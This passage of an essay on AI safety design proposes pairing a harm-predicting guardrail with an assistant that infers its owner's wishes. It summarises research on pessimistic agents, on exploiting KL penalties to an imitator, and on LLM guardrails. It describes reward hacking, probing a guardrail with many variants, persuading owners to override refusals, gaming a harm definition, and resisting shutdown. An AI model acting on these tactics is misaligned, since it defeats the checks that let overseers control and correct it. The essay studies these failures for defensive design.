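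The system runs the check before it asks the question, because an owner who approves a deletion will be annoyed to learn that the system would have refused it anyway.

Suppose the Scaffold refuses when harm is at least 10% likely and leaves the decision to the assistant when it is less than 1% likely. The outcome then depends on what the system knows about the backup and about the owner:

| Confidence that the owner has no use for the project files | Somebody opened the backup this morning (harm 0.1%) | An employee remembers seeing the backup (harm 5%) | Only the old log mentions a backup (harm 41%) |
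|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Delete | Ask about the backup | Refuse |
| 80% | Ask about the project files | Ask about both | Refuse |

When the backup is safe, only the owner's wishes matter, and the assistant behaves as it would in an ordinary assistance game. When the backup is in doubt, the employee with the key to the second machine may be a better person to ask than the owner. When the old log is the only evidence for the backup, the assistant won't go ahead with the deletion until it opens the backup, however confident it is about the owner's wishes.

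Each part would make mistakes without the other. An assistant rewarded only for the owner's wishes about the project files would delete the archive whenever it was 99.9% confident, even with a 41% chance of losing the tax records. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would approve the deletion in four of the six cases, including two with a 20% chance that the owner needs the project files.

### A pessimist with a mentor

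*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious about the world and can hand its decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to world-models, which are theories of how observations and rewards follow from actions. At each step, it selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

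Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent assigns 90% probability to a theory in which the backup exists and deleting the archive is worth 0.9. It assigns 7% to a theory in which somebody wiped the second machine and deletion is worth 0. Compressing the files is worth 0.6 in both. An agent that averaged over its theories would delete the archive. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only the first theory and also deletes it. With β = 0.95, it considers both theories and compresses the files.

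Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs to learn from a mentor who does. At each step it draws one world-model and one theory of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. Suppose that in this draw the mentor would move the files to a cheaper disk, which is worth 0.85, or 0.25 more than compressing them. The agent hands the decision to the mentor if this advantage exceeds a random number drawn uniformly between, say, 0 and 2, which happens one time in eight. It also hands over the decision whenever every plan has a worst case of 0.

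Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, within a class of events that a computer can recognise with limited time and memory:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares that model with a modified copy, which is identical to it until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The two models fit the evidence equally well until then, so the copy keeps its share of the agent's belief. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always includes the copy among the theories it considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan or turns to the mentor.

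The theorem is attractive for disasters that the designers didn't foresee, because nobody has to describe E in advance. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and the doctored copy is a thousand times less probable than the true model, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could make the decisions for an initial period, which would give the true model a much larger share of the agent's belief before the agent takes over.

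The theorem protects only against kinds of events that have not happened before. For example, once the mentor has deleted a file that had no copy, the guarantee no longer covers that kind of event. The theorem also assumes that the true world-model is among the agent's hypotheses, and nobody can compute the agent's policy unless the hypotheses are very simple.

This agent is uncertain about theories of the world and defers to a mentor, but it is not uncertain about its objective in the assistance-game sense. It receives its reward as a number at every step and turns to the mentor when the mentor might get more reward. If that number doesn't reflect what the owner wants, the mentor's answer does not correct the goal.

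In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent similarly cautious by having it consider losses larger than any it can actually suffer. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids novel schemes. If it already earns 0.9 and L is 1,000, a new scheme can add at most 0.1, so in a one-step version of the choice, even a 0.01% chance of the large loss is enough to make the agent reject the scheme.

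### Why an accurate imitator is a weak restraint

Another way to restrain an agent is to reward it for results while penalising it for departing from what a trusted person would do. Developers do something like this when they train a language model with rewards but keep it close to the original model, which only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail when the agent is compared with a Bayesian imitator of the trusted person instead of the person. Russell is a co-author, so the paper belongs to both programmes.

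The penalty is the relative entropy between the agent's behaviour and the imitator's predictions, measured in nats. If the agent is certain to take an action to which the imitator assigns probability p, the penalty is ln(1/p). If p is one in 22,000, the penalty is about 10 nats.

A good Bayesian imitator cannot rule much out in a situation it has never seen. One of its hypotheses is that the trusted person behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. The evidence so far can't count against this hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the change in behaviour takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the one in which the person always behaves normally. The agent can then wait for the event and maximise its reward, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

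Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. The penalty depends on how long a description it takes to specify the reward, the event and one further number, and it doesn't grow with the time the agent spends acting. More data on the trusted person helps only as the simple events that have not yet happened run out, which happens extraordinarily slowly. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that were absent from earlier data.

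Adding the same kind of doctored hypothesis made the pessimistic agent safer, because that agent took the worst case over its hypotheses and the addition deterred it. The imitator instead averages over its hypotheses, so a reward-seeking agent can exploit the addition.

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, an openly available model, played the student and served as the imitator. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model, with empty replies counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Switching to silence used much of the budget early on, but staying silent then used very little. A third model rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the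 trained teacher's 89% of the time, and 85% of the time when the budget was 10 nats.

This result supports only part of the theory. The theory predicts that behaviour with nearly the highest possible reward will be simple, but according to the paper, silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The experiment also used one task and a handful of training runs. It does show that an agent can stay close to an imitator by the usual measure and still do something a real teacher almost never would.

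Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses describe what the owner would do about the full disk:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the files | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Move them to another disk | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
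| Delete them | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 0% | 25% |

If the agent is restrained by the average of the hypotheses' predictions, it can make deletion certain at a KL divergence of 3.7 nats, but the divergence becomes infinite if the imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. Those lowest probabilities add up to only 75%, and the system uses the remaining 25% to ask for help. If the true description of the owner is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator restrains the agent at least as tightly as the owner's real behaviour would. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the imitator because nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic model.

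The Predictor in the combined design estimates harm instead of imitating people, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem still gives designers a reason to base refusals on the worst plausible theory when a goal-seeking agent makes the proposals, because even a correctly computed average over theories can leave small gaps for the agent to exploit.

### What LawZero plans to build

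Bengio has described the simplest use of Scientist AI with agents as rejecting an untrusted agent's action if it is likely to cause harm. He also wants to explore how the same foundation could support safe agents. In its July 2026 announcement, LawZero said that it was researching agentic extensions and that the published safety argument doesn't cover them.

The 2026 paper requires every choice the Scaffold makes to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. This requirement leaves two ways to build the assistant, with different weaknesses.

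The Scaffold could do the assistance-game calculation itself. It would get the 20% probability that the owner needs the project files from the Predictor, combine it with payoffs of 10 and −30 written in the code, and calculate that it should ask. Nobody would have trained anything to pursue the owner's goals, and an auditor could read the payoffs. But the program's search would be simple, and a mistake in the Predictor would affect both the assistant's choice and the check on it.

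Alternatively, developers could train a separate assistant, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for Minecraft. It would probably be more capable, but its choices would come from a neural network that nobody can audit in the same way, so the Scaffold would have to treat it as untrusted. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this use of Scientist AI, as a guardrail for advanced agents whose actions people do not fully trust.

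In a security example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, to interrupt an essential service and to introduce a new weakness. The paper recommends combining these estimates with independent verification and operational controls.

Researchers have already used language models as guardrails for agents. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail labels each action a computer-using agent proposes as allowed, unrelated to the user's instruction, or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another. The "unrelated" label is a crude check of whether an action serves the user's goal, but the system keeps no probabilities over what the user might want.

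*SafePred* (2026) adds predictions of an action's consequences to a guardrail. It reports a safety score above 97.6% on two benchmarks and, on one of them, 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that only react to the current state. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence over an agent's actions didn't steadily improve safety. The strictest use of predictions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, the agents could finish fewer tasks, and the method needed much more computation. These mixed results show that a forecast doesn't automatically make an agent safer, but they don't count directly against a Predictor trained as Bengio's group proposes, because these guardrails are ordinary language models.

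### Who has the last word

Suppose the system refuses to delete the archive because only the old log mentions a backup, and the owner replies, "Delete it anyway." If the owner can override the refusal, the guardrail is only advisory, and a careless or malicious owner will ignore it. If the owner can't, the system has overruled them about their own files, perhaps because of a badly written definition of harm.

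A veto leaves the final decision to whoever defined harm, and they did so in advance, knowing nothing about this archive. A reasonable rule would let the owner accept losses that affect only the owner, such as the project files, and require someone else's consent for losses that affect others. The tax authority has an interest in the tax records, so the firm's accountant might have to agree to losing them. This works only if the designers can tell the two kinds of loss apart, which is harder for something like a file on a former employee.

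Overrides also give the assistant a new incentive to word its requests persuasively, since it gains from every override if it expects the deletion to please the owner. The Scaffold could remove much of the opportunity to do this by writing the request itself, using a fixed form that includes the Predictor's estimate and the reason for the refusal.

An order to stop needs a different rule. Suppose the owner tells the system to shut down while it is transferring the month's wages, and the Predictor estimates that stopping will probably leave people unpaid. If the Scaffold could veto harmful shutdowns as it can veto harmful deletions, the system would keep running against the owner's order, which both programmes aim to prevent. The safer rule is that the system acts only if the assistant and the guardrail both support the action, and stops if the owner alone orders it to. Under this rule, the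 owner will sometimes stop the system at a bad moment, and in this example the wages would be late.

### Shared mistakes

Two checks catch more mistakes than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the assistant proposes a harmful deletion in 5% of cases, and the guardrail approves 5% of harmful deletions. If the errors are independent, a harmful deletion gets through in 1 in 400 cases. If both errors have the same cause, it could get through in as many as 1 in 20.

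The assistant and the Predictor could make the same mistake if developers train them on the same text. Both may learn that a backup reported as finished can usually be restored, and both would then be wrong about one that finished but saved damaged files. The owner may have read the same log, in which case asking the owner adds no protection either.

Training the two parts on different data would help, but it could also give them different beliefs about the backup. Because the assistant also needs facts to interpret the owner's wishes, such a disagreement may lead the system to ask the owner confusing questions or refuse its own reasonable proposals. An easier protection is to gather evidence that depends on neither part's training, for example by opening a few files on the second machine and comparing them with the originals.

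### An assistant that looks for gaps in the check

A guardrail that wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand is very reliable if the assistant proposes only one action. If the assistant tries a thousand variants of a harmful plan and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. This can happen even if the assistant intends no harm, because rewarding it for finished work also reinforces proposals that the guardrail approved by mistake.

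Feedback makes this worse because explaining a refusal, as *OSGuard* does, not only helps an assistant find a harmless alternative but also shows it where the limit lies. A designer can cap the number of attempts, send repeated refusals to a person, and avoid training the assistant on the guardrail's verdicts, though each measure makes the system somewhat less useful.

The definition of harm is under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one for the Predictor because it has no incentive to exploit gaps in the definition, but a reward-trained assistant does have that incentive. For example, if harm is defined as losing records that the law requires, an assistant might reduce the tax records to barely legible scans, which technically preserves them.

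### Questions can do harm too

Asking, so far the safe option between acting and refusing, can also cause harm. If the disk will fill up within the hour, the payment system may stop before an answer arrives. If the archive documents a fraud, asking the whole office whether anybody still needs it may warn the person responsible, who will say no. An owner who gets thirty requests a day will start approving them without reading them, which makes every later approval less informative.

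The Scaffold should therefore treat a question as an action and check it like any other, comparing the probability of harm if the system sends it with the probability if it doesn't. The check also has to cover who receives the question and how it is worded. If the check blocks the question, or nobody answers in time, the system needs a default that is safe for the particular situation. Leaving the files alone is usually safe, but when the disk is nearly full, moving them to another disk is better.

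### Which guarantees survive

The 2026 safety theorem depends on consequence-invariance, so it doesn't cover an assistant that developers train with rewards. It would also stop covering the Predictor if a company kept whichever version of the guardrail let the assistant finish more tasks.

The theorem also assumes that the guardrail is adequate over the whole period of use, which is much harder to check for an agent that takes thousands of steps than for a system that answers occasional questions. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, as they would if every firm had one.

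The off-switch theorem doesn't fully carry over to the combined system either, because it assumes that the human's answer decides what happens. Here the guardrail may refuse an action that the owner has approved, which makes asking about that action less valuable. Most of that value returns if the Scaffold checks actions first and asks only about those it would allow, which is another reason to check before asking.

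The combination still provides something that neither part has alone. The assistant contributes a reason to act, a way of weighing gains against losses, and questions that reveal what the owner wants. The Predictor estimates harm to anyone the definition covers and is not rewarded for making that estimate low. It contributes no goals, even good ones. LawZero says the Predictor's training does not produce a flatterer, a schemer or a saint.

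### An experiment that could decide it

A fair test needs four systems built on the same underlying model. The first takes the user's instruction literally and has no guardrail. The second assigns probabilities to what the user might want and may ask questions. The third takes the instruction literally but has a Predictor as its guardrail. The fourth has both. Researchers could run them in a simulated office where each task hides the user's real wishes and some facts about the world. In some tasks the danger would come from misreading the user, in others from a false belief about the facts, and in others from both. Many tasks should contain no danger, so that researchers can measure how often each system refuses or asks questions unnecessarily.

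The comparison has to hold usefulness constant, because a system that refuses everything causes no harm by acting. The researchers would adjust all four systems until they finished the same share of tasks while asking the same number of questions and using the same computing budget. The combination would be an improvement if it caused less harm than the better of the two partial systems. If harm occurred in 2% of tasks for the better partial system and 1% for the combination, the researchers would need to test each system on about 2,300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

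Two additions would test the difficulties specific to the combination. The researchers could plant the same false report in the data of both the assistant and the Predictor, and measure how much of the advantage remains. They could also keep the guardrail fixed while training the assistant for longer, and see whether harm rises as the assistant gets better at obtaining approval. If it does, scoring the Predictor's forecasts separately on recorded runs, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* does, would show whether the forecasts were wrong or the Scaffold used good forecasts badly.
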